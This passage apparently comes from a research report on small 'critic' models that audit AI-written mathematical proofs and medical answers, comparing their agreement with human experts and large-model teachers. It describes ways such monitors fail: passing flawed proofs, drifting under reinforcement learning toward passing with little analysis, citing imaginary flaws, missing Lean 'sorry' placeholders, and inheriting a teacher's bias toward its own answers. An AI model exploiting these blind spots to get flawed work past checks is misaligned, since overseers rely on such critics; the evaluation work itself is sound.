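The last column gives the *precision* of a pass. *Recall*, the share of sound proofs that pass, is 91% under the majority rule and 78% under the unanimous rule. The unanimous rule is better when accepting a flawed proof would do more harm than having experts reread sound ones. Even so, human graders had failed 45 of the proofs that passed unanimously, or about one in seven. Thirty-two of these were near misses with a human grade of 4 or 5, which the models could not give because they could answer only 0, 1, 6 or 7.

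Grayzel repeated the test on ProofBench and found the same trade-off between precision and recall, but the ranking of the individual models reversed, with Gemma going from worst to best. An auditor can probably rely on the effect of the voting rule more than on any finding about which cheap model is best.

On a sample of 200 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B alone did about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 at a hundredth of the price ($0.0016 per proof instead of $0.162). It agreed with the human pass or fail decision 85.1% of the time on average over four runs, and 87.5% in the best run, compared with 85.5% for Claude Opus 4.7.

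The cheap models matched a frontier model in Grayzel's test but trailed in Naik and colleagues' tests. Grayzel suggests that the reference solution helped them. This is plausible, and it would make the result less relevant to auditing new mathematics, where no reference solution exists. But Dekoninck and colleagues found that giving judges the official solution made no significant difference to their accuracy. Grayzel also used a more lenient pass mark and ran each model at its strongest reasoning setting, which may explain part of the result.

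Reference material seems to help models assign exact grades. Ospanov and colleagues measured agreement by a weighted kappa, which penalises large differences between grades more than small ones. Agreement between their two experts was 0.76. The best model reached 0.53 without a reference solution and marking scheme, and even with both, no model given ordinary grading instructions reached 0.70.

### Training a critic on proofs

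Dekoninck and colleagues trained a much smaller critic, with 8 billion parameters, on 1,733 human-graded proofs from their corpus. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding the critic when its verdict matched the human grade. They then tested it on 292 proofs of other problems from the same kinds of competition. The critic judged 83.8% of them correctly, or 88.1% when they took the majority of five verdicts on each proof. Before this training, the model scored 70.7%, and rejecting every proof would have scored 64%.

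The critic's 88.1% equals Gemini 2.5 Pro's score under the same majority rule and is close to the 90.4% agreement between human graders. The human figure comes from double-graded proofs across the corpus rather than from these 292, but the comparison is reasonable because the test proofs came from similar competitions. The larger problem is that little of the gain carried over to other mathematics. On 560 solutions to undergraduate problems, which were almost absent from the training data, the critic scored 75.0% and its starting model 72.1%, a gain of about 3 points compared with 13 on the competition proofs.

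These labels came from people, so the critic is not imitation-trained. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to imitation. Three models judged each proof five times in total, and the team kept only the proofs on which all five verdicts agreed. They then grouped the proofs by problem source, the model that wrote the proof and the prompt it followed. People checked a sample from each group in three rounds, and the team discarded any group in which the models' verdicts matched the human ones too rarely. The last round required 90% agreement. Twelve of the 30 groups failed, and agreement in the other 18 averaged 94.3%.

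This procedure took fewer than 100 hours of human work. Yang and colleagues estimate that grading all the proofs by hand would have taken at least 1,200. The models labeled about 15,000 of the 20,904 training examples, and most of the rest were official solutions or students' work. Labeling this way probably left out some hard cases, which agreement filters tend to remove.

On 238 proofs with human labels, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 76.8%, up from 71.6% before training, and a 32-billion version scored 82.4%. Two of the teachers, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored about 74.5% on the same test. With so few proofs, the 8-billion version's lead over them could be due to chance, but a critic trained only on unanimous verdicts can in principle avoid errors that only one teacher makes.

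Despite its overall accuracy, the small critic still passed more than four in ten of the 97 flawed test proofs after training. It caught about 57% of them, up from 44% before training. Yang and colleagues sorted the flawed proofs by type of error, and the trained critic caught between 56% and 62% of each type. The overall catch rates and the total accuracy together imply a false-alarm rate of about 10% both before and after training, so the training improved the critic where it was weakest, at catching flawed proofs.

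Part of the difficulty is how reinforcement learning rewards a critic. Early in training, the critic tends to pass proofs, and explaining a pass takes fewer words than locating a flaw. One standard way of weighting the reward strengthens short successful responses most, so the critic drifted towards passing proofs with almost no analysis. Yang and colleagues changed the weighting to prevent this. They had also tried fine-tuning the critic on the teachers' written analyses, but its reasoning got worse, probably because it learned the teachers' style more than their mathematics.

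They also tested their own critic and the one from Dekoninck and colleagues on both test sets. Both critics started from the same 8-billion-parameter model. The table gives the percentage of proofs each critic judged correctly.

| | Yang and colleagues' test | Open Proof Corpus test |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.6 | 70.8 |
| Trained on human grades | 64.6 | 82.0 |
| Trained on unanimous model verdicts | 76.8 | 75.7 |

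Each critic did best on the test that came from the same source as its training data. On the other test, the critic trained on human grades did worse than the model it was trained from. Yang and colleagues credit their critic's steadier performance to a larger and more varied training set, and removing any one kind of variety did lower its score. For an auditor, the table indicates that better labels do not make up for a mismatch between the training proofs and the proofs being audited.

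Ospanov and colleagues tried something closer to plain imitation. Claude Opus 4.6 planted errors in correct solutions to match a target grade and wrote a justification for the grade, and two smaller models were trained to reproduce these grades and justifications. With a reference solution and marking scheme, training raised a 9-billion-parameter model's agreement with the target grades from 0.02 to 0.35, measured by weighted kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Without this material, which an auditor of original work would not have, the model's kappa rose only from 0.06 to 0.07, and a trained 27-billion-parameter model reached only 0.06. Both models answered without reasoning first, which must have hurt their performance.

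### Labels from a formal checker

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses the proof checker Lean to label individual proof steps without human grading. A Claude model writes a proof in numbered steps, each with a sentence of ordinary prose and matching Lean code. The model gets no feedback from Lean, so it cannot correct its mistakes. Every step before the first one that Lean rejects gets the label "correct", and that step and all later ones get "incorrect". A second model then judges whether the failure was in the mathematics or only in the code. The critic learns from the prose and the labels and never receives Lean code.

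The resulting dataset has 10,634 proofs and about 152,000 labelled steps. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter critic on it and compared this critic with the same model trained on PRM800K, an older dataset of human labels for the steps of short mathematics solutions. On 200 held-out proofs, the Lean-trained critic labelled every step correctly 74.7% of the time, compared with 60.3% for the critic trained on human labels and 48.2% for the untrained model. On IMO-GradingBench, its balanced accuracy was 66.4%, compared with 57.0% for the critic trained on human labels and 53.8% for the untrained model. The four commercial models they tested scored between 80.7% and 85.4%, and doubling the critic's size did not close the gap.

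The Lean labels are also less reliable for rejected steps than for accepted ones. Claude Opus 5, acting as a blind judge, disputed only 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct but found no error in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. Lean can reject code even when the sentence beside it is sound. The team then removed every proof whose first failure seemed to lie in the code. In the two largest remaining categories of error, Opus 5 still considered 13 of every 30 rejected steps sound. Opus 5 can be wrong too, but a critic trained on these labels probably learns to object to some valid steps.

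OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and three Claude models (Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) each got at least one step label wrong on the same 26 of the study's 200 held-out proofs. Given their individual error rates, independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such proof. Some of the 26 look like shared blind spots. In one, the proof justifies a difficult count only by a vague appeal to induction. Two of the models accepted every step, and the other two objected only at the following step, which counts as an error even though they rejected the proof. Other cases depend on conventions, such as marking the last step wrong when a proof stops short of its conclusion, and some of the reference labels may be mistaken. The 26 proofs therefore show that agreement among strong models is weak evidence of correctness, but they don't show how often all four would pass a flawed proof.

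Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not train a critic on the same proofs with labels from a large model, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from Lean and how much from training on full proofs instead of short solutions.

### Are the criticisms themselves correct?

A critic can reject a flawed proof by citing an error that isn't there. If training rewards only the verdict, as it did for ProofVerifier and the Open Proof Corpus critic, the critic gets the same reward whether the error it cites is real or not. This does little harm if the auditor only counts rejections, but a mathematician who checks the criticism will waste time and may wrongly conclude that the proof is fine.

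Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, addressed this with a second verifier that checks the first one's criticisms. Their system is a large model, not a small critic, but the method could apply to either. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the first verifier learned to predict those scores and list the flaws it found. Mathematicians then scored the verifier's analyses, judging whether the flaws were real and justified the score. The second verifier learned from these judgements. In further training, the first verifier's reward became the product

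R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

where R_format is 1 if the response has the required form, R_score is higher the closer the predicted score is to the expert's, and R_meta is the second verifier's rating of the analysis. Because the terms multiply, a correct score supported by an imaginary flaw earns little or nothing.

The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores stayed as accurate. The second verifier gave those ratings and had also supplied the reward, so part of the rise may reflect criticisms that this verifier rates highly even though they are no better. Ratings of the analyses by mathematicians, before and after, would be more convincing.

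Shao and colleagues also used the two verifiers to label new proofs. The first verifier analyses a proof many times, and the second checks every reported flaw. A proof gets a low score only if the second verifier confirms enough of the analyses that gave it that score. If the second verifier confirms no flaws, the proof gets full marks. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts but give no figure. The procedure is weakest when it awards full marks, because the second verifier checks only the flaws that the first one reports. If the first verifier misses a proof's errors in every analysis, the proof enters the training data as correct.

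### Research-level proofs

Competition problems have short statements, known solutions and settled standards of rigour, whereas research proofs often rely on specialised results and unstated conventions. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) tested large models on 21 AI-written proofs from FirstProof, a challenge built on research questions. Experts had judged 11 valid and 10 flawed.

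GPT-5.4 and Codex 5.4, reading each proof as a whole, passed about two of the ten flawed proofs and rejected roughly three or four of the eleven valid ones. Both models passed the same flawed proof in every trial because it made false claims about unfamiliar mathematics in an argument that looked rigorous. They objected to valid proofs over nonexistent gaps or unexplained standard notation.

Sun's own method makes the model write out each step in detail and list every outside result the step depends on. It rejected all ten flawed proofs but also three of the valid ones. One of the three treated certain groups as linear, meaning that matrices can represent them. Specialists take this for granted, but the general definition does not guarantee it. On this evidence, Sun's method is stricter but no more accurate than having the model read one sentence at a time without the extra structure. Both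 methods gave 18 correct verdicts out of 21, but the simpler one passed one flawed proof and rejected two valid ones.

The test is small, and the proofs and expert comments are public. Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 21 right when simply asked to find flaws, but Sun suspects the model had already seen material from the challenge. Sun did not test small critics. They would probably do worse, since many of the errors came from unfamiliarity with the field, and small models generally know less.

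### When can Lean replace a critic?

If the audited model writes its proof in Lean as well as in prose, an auditor can use Lean to check the reasoning. The result does not depend on the proof's field or on how persuasive the argument looks. Writing such proofs used to be the main obstacle. In 2025, Dekoninck and colleagues found that the best formal prover they compared solved under 19% of a set of undergraduate problems, while Gemini 2.5 Pro proved almost 83% of them in prose. Models have since become much better at Lean. The Claude models in Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' project wrote more than 6,000 proofs that Lean accepted, each in a single attempt with at most one repair to the code. Lean is still harder to use in research areas whose definitions nobody has added to its library.

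A proof that compiles in Lean can still be incomplete, because Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing argument. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found one proof with this placeholder among the training proofs they had labelled correct. An auditor should therefore also search for "sorry" in the proof and in any earlier results it uses.

Lean also cannot check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0. Someone who overlooks this when translating a claim about differences can end up with a correct proof of a different claim. A translator may also add assumptions that contradict one another, and then Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion.

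One theorem in *LeanPRM* differs harmlessly from its Lean version. Given 1,985 distinct natural numbers whose prime factors are all below 26, the theorem is that four of them multiply to a perfect fourth power. The Lean version allows zero as one of the numbers because Lean's library gives zero an empty list of prime factors. The theorem remains true, since any product that includes zero is 0, which equals 0⁴. But Lean would not have flagged the difference even if it had made the theorem trivial.

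Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement with the original. This is usually much less work than checking the proof, because the statement and its definitions may take up a few lines while the proof runs to hundreds, but it requires a person who knows both the mathematics and Lean's conventions. A small critic could do this instead, but its verdicts would need testing against those of human experts, just like its verdicts on prose proofs.

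## How well do small critics judge medical answers?

The best small critics agree with physicians about as often as physicians agree with one another. But most tests give the critic information that a hospital would not have when checking new replies, such as a physician's checklist for the case or the patient's eventual diagnosis. The clearest example of a critic trained by imitation mostly compares texts with their sources, and it still passes about a quarter of the texts that physicians consider unsafe.

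### How often do physicians agree?

How much physicians disagree depends on the task. Aali and colleagues asked physicians to grade the risk in medical texts as none, low, moderate or high, and had more than one physician grade 90 of the 840 texts. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted much like kappa. Alpha was 0.94 for Spanish translations of hospital notes and 0.90 for answers to medication questions, but only 0.56 for one-sentence summaries of patients' queries. Each figure is based on 15 texts, so only the large differences are meaningful.

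Critics tend to do worse where physicians disagree more, but disagreement does not explain every poor result. The critic that Aali and colleagues trained did worse on the Spanish translations than on four of the other five tasks, even though the physicians agreed most about the translations.

Agreement also depends on how an answer is written. In *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), two groups of Chinese physicians judged the same answers from 11 models, using a checklist of 30 yes-or-no criteria for each case. The study measured agreement by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the criteria an answer meets and those it fails. A score of 1 is perfect, and coin-flipping would give about 0.5 when the two labels are equally common. Agreement ranged from 0.71 to 0.84, depending on which model had written the answers.

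In one of these cases, a patient with diabetes and high blood pressure reported dizziness and chest tightness. The two groups' agreement was 0.92 on Grok 4.1 Fast's answer and 0.25 on Claude Opus 4.6's. Claude's answer was broadly sensible but left some specifics implicit, including when to seek emergency care. The physicians disagreed about whether general advice met a specific criterion. An auditor could avoid some of this disagreement by deciding in advance whether implied advice counts.

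### What does "as good as a physician" mean?

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations to Japanese medicine. Two physicians independently judged whether a model's answers met the criteria for each case, and they agreed on 75.6% of 911 criteria, with a kappa of 0.51. A physician-led review then settled the disagreements. Nine automated graders scored between 0.795 and 0.851 on a balanced F1 measure against the settled labels, while the two physicians scored 0.756 against each other.

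All nine graders therefore seem to beat the physicians, but the comparison is unfair, because the graders' scores are against the settled labels and the physicians' scores are against each other. Suppose the review kept every label on which the physicians agreed. Each physician then matches the settled label on those 75.6% of criteria, and on the remaining 24.4% exactly one of the two is right. On average, a physician matches the settled labels

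75.6% + 24.4% / 2 = 87.8%

of the time, slightly more often than the best grader appears to. This figure flatters the physicians, since their own votes helped to produce the labels. A fair test would compare the grader and a new physician with the same panel.

Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters and no special training for the task, scored highest at 0.851. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.850 and GPT-6.1-Sol scored 0.795. A large model apparently has little advantage at deciding whether an answer meets a criterion that a physician has already written.

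Aali and colleagues use "as good as a physician" in a different sense. On the 90 texts that several physicians had graded, they compared GPT-4o and a randomly chosen physician with the majority grade, and found that GPT-4o was at most slightly worse than the physician. They did not test their 4-billion-parameter critic this way, so the result is not evidence in the critic's favour.

### MedVAL: a critic trained without physicians' labels

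MedVAL, a training method from Aali and colleagues, uses GPT-4o as the teacher and about 2,000 inputs, such as radiology findings or patients' questions. Each input has a clean text, which GPT-4o writes if no expert version exists, and a damaged text, into which GPT-4o inserts errors of a randomly chosen severity. GPT-4o then grades both texts and lists their errors, and the small critic learns to reproduce the grades and lists.

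Before training, a filter removes examples on which the requested severity and the teacher's grade are too far apart. Let δ be the requested severity, which is 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, and let c and d be the teacher's grades for the clean and damaged texts on the same scale. The consistency score is

M = 1 − [c² + (d − δ)² + (d − c − δ)²] / 6

The first two terms penalise wrong grades for the individual texts, and the third penalises a wrong gap between the two grades. The bracket is at most 6, so dividing by 6 keeps M between 0 and 1. The filter keeps a pair of texts if M is at least 0.9.

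Suppose GPT-4o inserts a moderate-risk error, so δ = 0.67, and then grades both texts as having no risk. The score is 1 − (0 + 0.45 + 0.45) / 6 = 0.85, and the filter discards the pair. If GPT-4o instead grades the damaged text as low risk, d is 0.33, the score is about 0.96, and the filter keeps the pair. Aali and colleagues count low risk as safe and moderate risk as unsafe, so a text meant to be unsafe can pass the filter and be labeled safe in the critic's training data. That label may be correct, because models sometimes insert a milder error than requested, but the filter cannot distinguish this from a grading mistake by the teacher.

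The filter kept 57% of the examples. On the four-level scale, the critic's F1 score was 42.8% before training, 51.1% after training on all the examples and 52.7% after training on only those the filter kept. Most of the gain therefore came from the teacher's labels, and the filter's extra 1.6 points could be due to chance.

For the simpler choice between safe and unsafe, Aali and colleagues report a sensitivity of 0.839 and a specificity of 0.752, and they define sensitivity as the share of unsafe texts caught. The two labels appear to be the wrong way round. Physicians rated 44.4% of the texts unsafe and 55.6% safe. With the labels as printed, the critic's accuracy would be 0.444 × 0.839 + 0.556 × 0.752, or 79.1%. Swapping them gives 0.556 × 0.839 + 0.444 × 0.752, or 80.0%, which is the published accuracy. The figures for the other models also fit only if the labels are swapped. (The earlier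 estimate that about 55% of the test texts were unsafe relied on the printed labels, and the correct share is 44%.)

The printed figures show the critic catching slightly fewer unsafe texts after training, down from 85.8% to 83.9%. Correcting the swap turns this drop into a clear improvement.

| | Unsafe texts caught | Safe texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Critic before training | 64.3% | 14.2% |
| Critic after training | 75.2% | 16.1% |
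| GPT-4o, the teacher | 86.1% | 16.5% |

The trained critic missed about 93 of the 373 unsafe texts and raised false alarms on about 75 of the 467 safe ones. Training closed half the gap between the critic and the teacher in catching unsafe texts, and increased false alarms only slightly.

The study's headline result, a rise in average F1 from 66% to 83%, is harder to interpret. It averages five models, and almost four-fifths of the rise came from one of them, Llama 3.2 3B. Before training, that model flagged nearly every text as unsafe. Training cut its false-alarm rate from 91% to 8%, but also cut the share of unsafe texts it caught from 96% to 56%. The F1 score treats safe texts as the class to find, so it rose sharply even though the model missed more unsafe texts.

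The model had been told to insert many of the test errors, at a severity picked at random for each text. Others arose without instruction, and the physicians graded the texts without knowing about the insertions. Even so, fabricated claims were more than three times as common as missing ones in the test, whereas a hospital's model might leave things out more often than it invents them. And if unsafe replies were rare, most of the critic's flags would be false alarms.

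The critic's four-level score improved on five of the six tasks, including two it was not trained on. It fell from 0.55 to 0.49 on notes written from doctor–patient conversations, which had by far the longest inputs. Aali and colleagues also tried their method on MEDEC, an independent collection of medical errors, but only with GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, so it is uncertain how the small critic would do on errors collected by others.

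### Critics trained on physicians' judgements

Buckley and colleagues trained their 32-billion-parameter critic, PrecepTron, on physicians' scores for between 2 and 46 cases per task. They kept the original model's parameters fixed and trained a small set of additional ones for each marking scheme. The table shows how often each judge's score was close to the physicians' score, with kappa in brackets. A score counts as close if it is within one point on a scale of 0 to 5 for the two tasks that score only diagnoses, or within 10% of the maximum for the others.

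| Task | Before training | PrecepTron | Best large model | Physicians with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses for difficult published cases | 82% (0.55) | 92% (0.71) | 87% (0.65) | 92% (0.68) |
| Diagnostic reasoning | 46% (0.62) | 61% (0.80) | 68% (0.80) | 67% (0.92) |
| Treatment decisions | 72% (0.75) | 80% (0.78) | 84% (0.88) | 95% (0.90) |
| Consultation notes | 76% (0.54) | 81% (0.80) | 82% (0.81) | 77% (0.83) |
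| Diagnoses for emergency patients | 87% (0.68) | 91% (0.60) | 91% (0.77) | 88% (0.66) |

PrecepTron's percentages matched or exceeded the physicians' on three of the five tasks. It fell short by 6 points on diagnostic reasoning and by 15 on treatment decisions, which are probably the closest of these tasks to advising a patient. Measured by kappa, it exceeded the physicians only on the published cases. For emergency patients, training raised the percentage of close scores but lowered kappa from 0.68 to 0.60. This form of kappa penalises large errors heavily, so a critic can give scores close to the physicians' more often and still have a lower kappa.

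The training data contained far more high scores than low ones. To stop the critic from learning to give high scores by default, Buckley and colleagues repeated the rarer examples until the low, middle and high thirds of each scale were more evenly represented. On consultation notes, removing this step lowered kappa from 0.72 to 0.51 on average over three training runs, because the critic drifted towards the most common scores. The percentage of close scores fell only from 79% to 77%, so an auditor who looked only at that percentage would have missed the problem. Removing the step made little difference on the other four tasks.

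Putting physicians' scores into the prompt was less reliable than training on them. Five scored examples in the prompt lowered the untrained model's agreement on consultation notes from 76% to 67%. Automatically optimising the prompt lowered the model's agreement on treatment decisions from 72% to 63%.

Zheng and colleagues had many more labels. They trained an 8-billion-parameter critic on about 52,000 decisions by physicians about whether answers from 12 models met the checklist criteria. They then tested it on 82,500 decisions about answers from 11 other models.

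| | Agreement with first physician group | Agreement with second physician group |
|---|---|---|
| Critic before training | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Critic after training | 0.844 | 0.808 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 |

The two physician groups' agreement with each other averaged 0.77 across the 11 models, so the trained critic agreed with either group more than the groups agreed with each other. This comparison is fairer than the one in the Japanese study, since every figure measures agreement with one group's own labels. But the critic had a different advantage, because the test used new models but apparently the same 250 cases that supplied the training data. The critic had therefore probably learned how physicians applied each checklist to other answers, and it might do worse on new patients with new checklists.

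### Are physicians' labels better than a teacher's?

The MedVAL critic remained worse than its teacher at the safe/unsafe decision, but the critic trained by Zheng and colleagues matched physicians better than GPT-5.1 did. PrecepTron also beat GPT-5 and Claude on diagnostic reasoning after training on 93 scored answers to two cases, although Gemini did better. One would expect this pattern if physicians' labels let a small critic learn how a particular group of physicians judges, which a large model cannot know from its instructions alone.

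However, the studies do not isolate the effect of the labels, because the critics also differ in size (4, 8 and 32 billion parameters), task, scoring measure and amount of training data. MedVAL was also trained on deliberately damaged texts but tested against physicians' grades, while the other two critics were trained and tested on the same kind of label. A controlled comparison, which none of the three studies made, would train two copies of one small model on the same answers, one with a teacher's labels and the other with physicians' labels, and compare their judgments with those of a new panel.

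A critic trained on one panel's scores learns the panel's habits, including its leniency. In one published case, a 70-year-old woman had a racing heart because of a hole between her oesophagus and the sac around her heart, a complication of an earlier heart procedure. GPT-5, given only the first few words of the case, suggested an overactive thyroid and two heart-rhythm disorders. PrecepTron, a critic trained on physicians' scores, gave this list full marks. Buckley and colleagues call the verdict borderline and suggest that those physicians may have been lenient.

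### How well do large judges match physicians?

A critic trained by imitation needs a teacher that judges well, and large models score medical answers inconsistently. On the diagnostic-reasoning task in Buckley and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an average score of 74%, the same as the physicians did. GPT-5 gave the same answers 59% and Claude Opus 4.6 gave them 57%, using the same marking scheme.

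Adding or subtracting a constant would not correct Claude's scores, because its average was 17 points below the physicians' on published cases and 4 points above it on emergency patients. Averaging the three models' scores did not solve the problem either. On diagnostic reasoning, the combined score was close to the physicians' score for only 44% of answers, compared with 68% for Gemini alone.

Leniency matters most when the judge is looking for unsafe answers. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in HealthBench conversations and had four models reply. A good reply would acknowledge the missing information, ask about it or avoid a confident answer. Two independent clinicians and four large judges decided whether each of 50 replies had handled the gap appropriately.

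| | Replies approved |
|---|---|
| Stricter clinician | 52% |
| More lenient clinician | 70% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84% |

All four judges were clearly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician. The clinicians agreed moderately with each other (kappa = 0.47), so the size of the judges' error depends on which clinician an auditor trusts.

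All four judges approved 31 of the 50 replies, but the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of those 31, and the more lenient clinician rejected about one in six. When a reply counted as acceptable only if all four judges approved it, the panel agreed with the stricter clinician more than GPT-5.5 alone did (a kappa of 0.56 versus 0.26). With so few replies, these figures are very uncertain.

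The deletions were also crude. Afrasyab checked the 33 shortened conversations behind the 50 replies and found that 14 could still be answered safely, and that 7 were requests for rewriting or administrative help, where caution about missing facts hardly applies. These poor examples do not explain the judges' leniency, because the gap between the judges and a majority of the human raters was larger on the clearly clinical cases with important information missing than on the full set.

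Large judges can also be too strict. In Zheng and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 decided that answers met 36.9% of the criteria, while the two physician groups put the figure at 51.0% and 54.3%. GPT-5.1 had a strict prompt and specific criteria to check, whereas Afrasyab's judges made a single decision about whether a reply was cautious enough. A developer therefore has to measure a teacher's leniency on the task that the critic will perform.

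Different aspects of an answer may also need separate measurements. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) used scores from six physicians to tune the instructions of a judge with 120 billion parameters. The physicians and the judge scored second opinions on difficult cases, giving 0 to 3 points on each of several criteria. After tuning, the judge's average error on treatment and monitoring plans fell from 0.89 points to 0.50, but its error on safety rose from 1.00 to 1.07. Its largest average error, 1.67 points, was on the final conclusion, even though it was given the correct diagnosis for that criterion. The published figures are consistent with only six to nine ratings for each of these three results, so the exact values are unreliable. Bokov and colleagues also cite a comparison of five judges with clinicians, in which the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings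 on only some of eleven criteria.

### Faithful to the source, or medically right?

In five of MedVAL's six tasks, the critic checks whether a text agrees with its source. In one example, a radiologist had written that there was nothing to suggest pneumonia, and the AI summarized this as "Suggestive of pneumonia". A critic can catch this error by comparing the two sentences, which requires some medical vocabulary but not the ability to diagnose pneumonia.

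A summary can be faithful to its source and still be wrong. If a patient's record lists the wrong dose of a drug, an accurate summary will repeat the error, and a critic that checks the summary against the record should pass it. Adding sensible advice can also make a summary unfaithful. One AI rewrite of a lung scan report for a patient added that it might be necessary to watch for respiratory infections. The physician rated this a moderate risk because the radiologist had not written it. That standard is reasonable for a summary but would be strange for a reply to a patient.

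In MedVAL's medication task, unlike the others, the critic sees only a patient's question and the AI's answer, so it has to rely on what it knows about drugs. Training raised its four-level score on this task from 0.36 to 0.56, one of its best results and an encouraging one for a model with 4 billion parameters. However, the physicians' grades may have measured something other than medical correctness. One patient asked when skin redness starts after using fluorouracil, a skin-cancer drug, and the AI answered that it typically takes two to four days. The physician objected that the reference did not support this, although the input contained only the question. If many of the grades followed this reasoning, a critic could score well by objecting to any specific claim, true or not.

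The checklists in the Chinese and Japanese studies also reduce the medical knowledge that a critic needs, because physicians have already decided what a good answer should contain and the critic only has to look for it. The verdicts therefore depend on the quality of the checklist. When Hisada and colleagues only translated one chest-pain case into Japanese, a criterion still required Brazilian emergency numbers, and none of 54 answers met it. They then rewrote the case for Japan, where the number is 119, and 48 of the 54 answers met the criterion. The grader applied both versions correctly, but with the first it would have marked down good advice to a Japanese patient.

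A marking scheme can also reward answers that barely depend on the patient. Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 the treatment questions with only the opening words of each case. On four of the five questions, PrecepTron gave its answers at least 80% of the available marks when GPT-5 had seen 50 tokens or fewer of the case. Many of the questions contain enough detail to prompt a reasonable general answer. A critic that follows such a scheme will pass an answer that ignores most of the case.

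In the hospital, a reply might repeat a patient's medication list correctly but advise resting until Monday despite a tight chest. A small critic with access to the patient's record could check the medication list, and MedVAL's results suggest it would catch many of the errors there. The critic couldn't use the record to check whether chest tightness can wait, and no physician has written a checklist for this message. The closest test of a small imitation-trained critic working without either kind of help is MedVAL's set of 135 medication answers.

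## Which of its teacher's errors does a critic inherit?

A critic inherits mainly the errors that its teacher makes consistently. The best direct evidence comes from critics that learn to overrate their teacher's answers. Several related effects have so far appeared only in other kinds of model, so we can only infer that they apply to critics.

### Random and patterned errors

Suppose a teacher labels 5,000 replies for the hospital and gets 10% of the labels wrong. If the errors are random, they average out, and a critic that can tell flawed replies from sound ones would judge every reply correctly with a cut-off at 0.5.

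Now suppose the teacher's 500 errors all concern replies that give sensible advice but leave out when to seek emergency care. The teacher passes every one of these replies. Nothing in the training data contradicts those labels, so the critic learns to pass such replies too and is right only 90% of the time.

Ranking these two critics by agreement with their teacher puts them in the wrong order, because the perfect critic agrees on 90% of replies and the critic with the blind spot agrees on 100%.

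Most real errors probably lie between these extremes. Suppose the teacher passes 60% of the replies that omit emergency advice. The critic learns a flag probability of 0.4 for such replies and, with the cut-off at 0.5, passes them all. Training therefore tends to remove mistakes that the teacher makes less than half the time on a given type of reply, and to make the critic repeat the more frequent ones every time. A cut-off below 0.4 would catch these replies but raise more false alarms.

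Averaging only works if the critic sees enough similar examples. Suppose the critic effectively takes a majority vote among the labels of similar replies, and each label has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. A vote among three labels is wrong 2.8% of the time, and a vote among five is wrong 0.9%. If a reply resembles no others, its one label still has a 10% chance of being wrong.

A student can therefore be more accurate than its teacher if the teacher is usually right about every type of reply that the student can distinguish, and the student sees enough of each type. The student's prior knowledge also helps. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from models of 1 to 3 billion that had already learned the task. Over 15 language tasks, the students' average score rose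 from 75.1% to 82.5%, above their teachers' 79.2%. On questions that the teacher got wrong but a student trained on true labels got right, the student trained on the teacher's labels was right 72% of the time.

The students gained most on tasks where their initial errors differed most from the teacher's. A small critic's teacher is instead the larger model and usually knows more, so the critic probably has less knowledge of its own with which to correct the teacher.

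### Critics that overrate their teacher's answers

Liu and colleagues tested directly whether a critic inherits a preference for its teacher's answers. They had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 compare the same pairs of answers, then trained separate copies of Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on each teacher's verdicts and written feedback. In some of the test pairs, GPT-4 had written the worse answer, under instructions to go off topic, include factual errors or leave things out, and another model had written the better one.

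The table gives the percentage of pairs that each judge decided correctly. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are collections of ordinary human preferences. The last two rows show results for Liu and colleagues' proposed remedy, which adds a second model to training.

| Judge (Mistral-7B) | MT-Bench | Chatbot Arena | Pairs with a bad GPT-4 answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training as a judge | 57.1 | 46.2 | 32.2 |
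| Taught by GPT-3.5 | 69.5 | 56.5 | 26.9 |
| Taught by GPT-4 | 70.0 | 58.3 | 18.2 |
| Taught by Qwen2.5-7B | 71.5 | 56.5 | 36.0 |
| GPT-4, with GPT-3.5 as second model | 71.5 | 59.8 | 39.1 |
| GPT-4, with Qwen2.5-7B as second model | 71.6 | 60.8 | 37.3 |

The judge taught by GPT-4 scored higher than the one taught by GPT-3.5 on ordinary preferences, but lower on the pairs with a bad GPT-4 answer. The same thing happened with a second training set, where the judge taught by GPT-4 scored 25.3% on those pairs and the one taught by GPT-3.5 scored 31.4%. Mistral-7B scored only 32.2% before it had any teacher, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so GPT-4 did not create the whole problem.

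Liu and colleagues separated the effect of the verdicts from that of the written feedback by keeping only the examples on which both teachers gave the same verdict. The gap between the two judges shrank from 8.7 points to 5.0 on the first training set but grew from 6.1 to 7.3 on the second. Since the verdicts were now identical, the remaining gap must come from the feedback.

Liu and colleagues conclude that biased verdicts also contribute, but their evidence is weaker. After the filtering, the judge taught by GPT-4 scored 18.0% on the first training set, no better than before. The gap shrank only because the judge taught by GPT-3.5 got worse.

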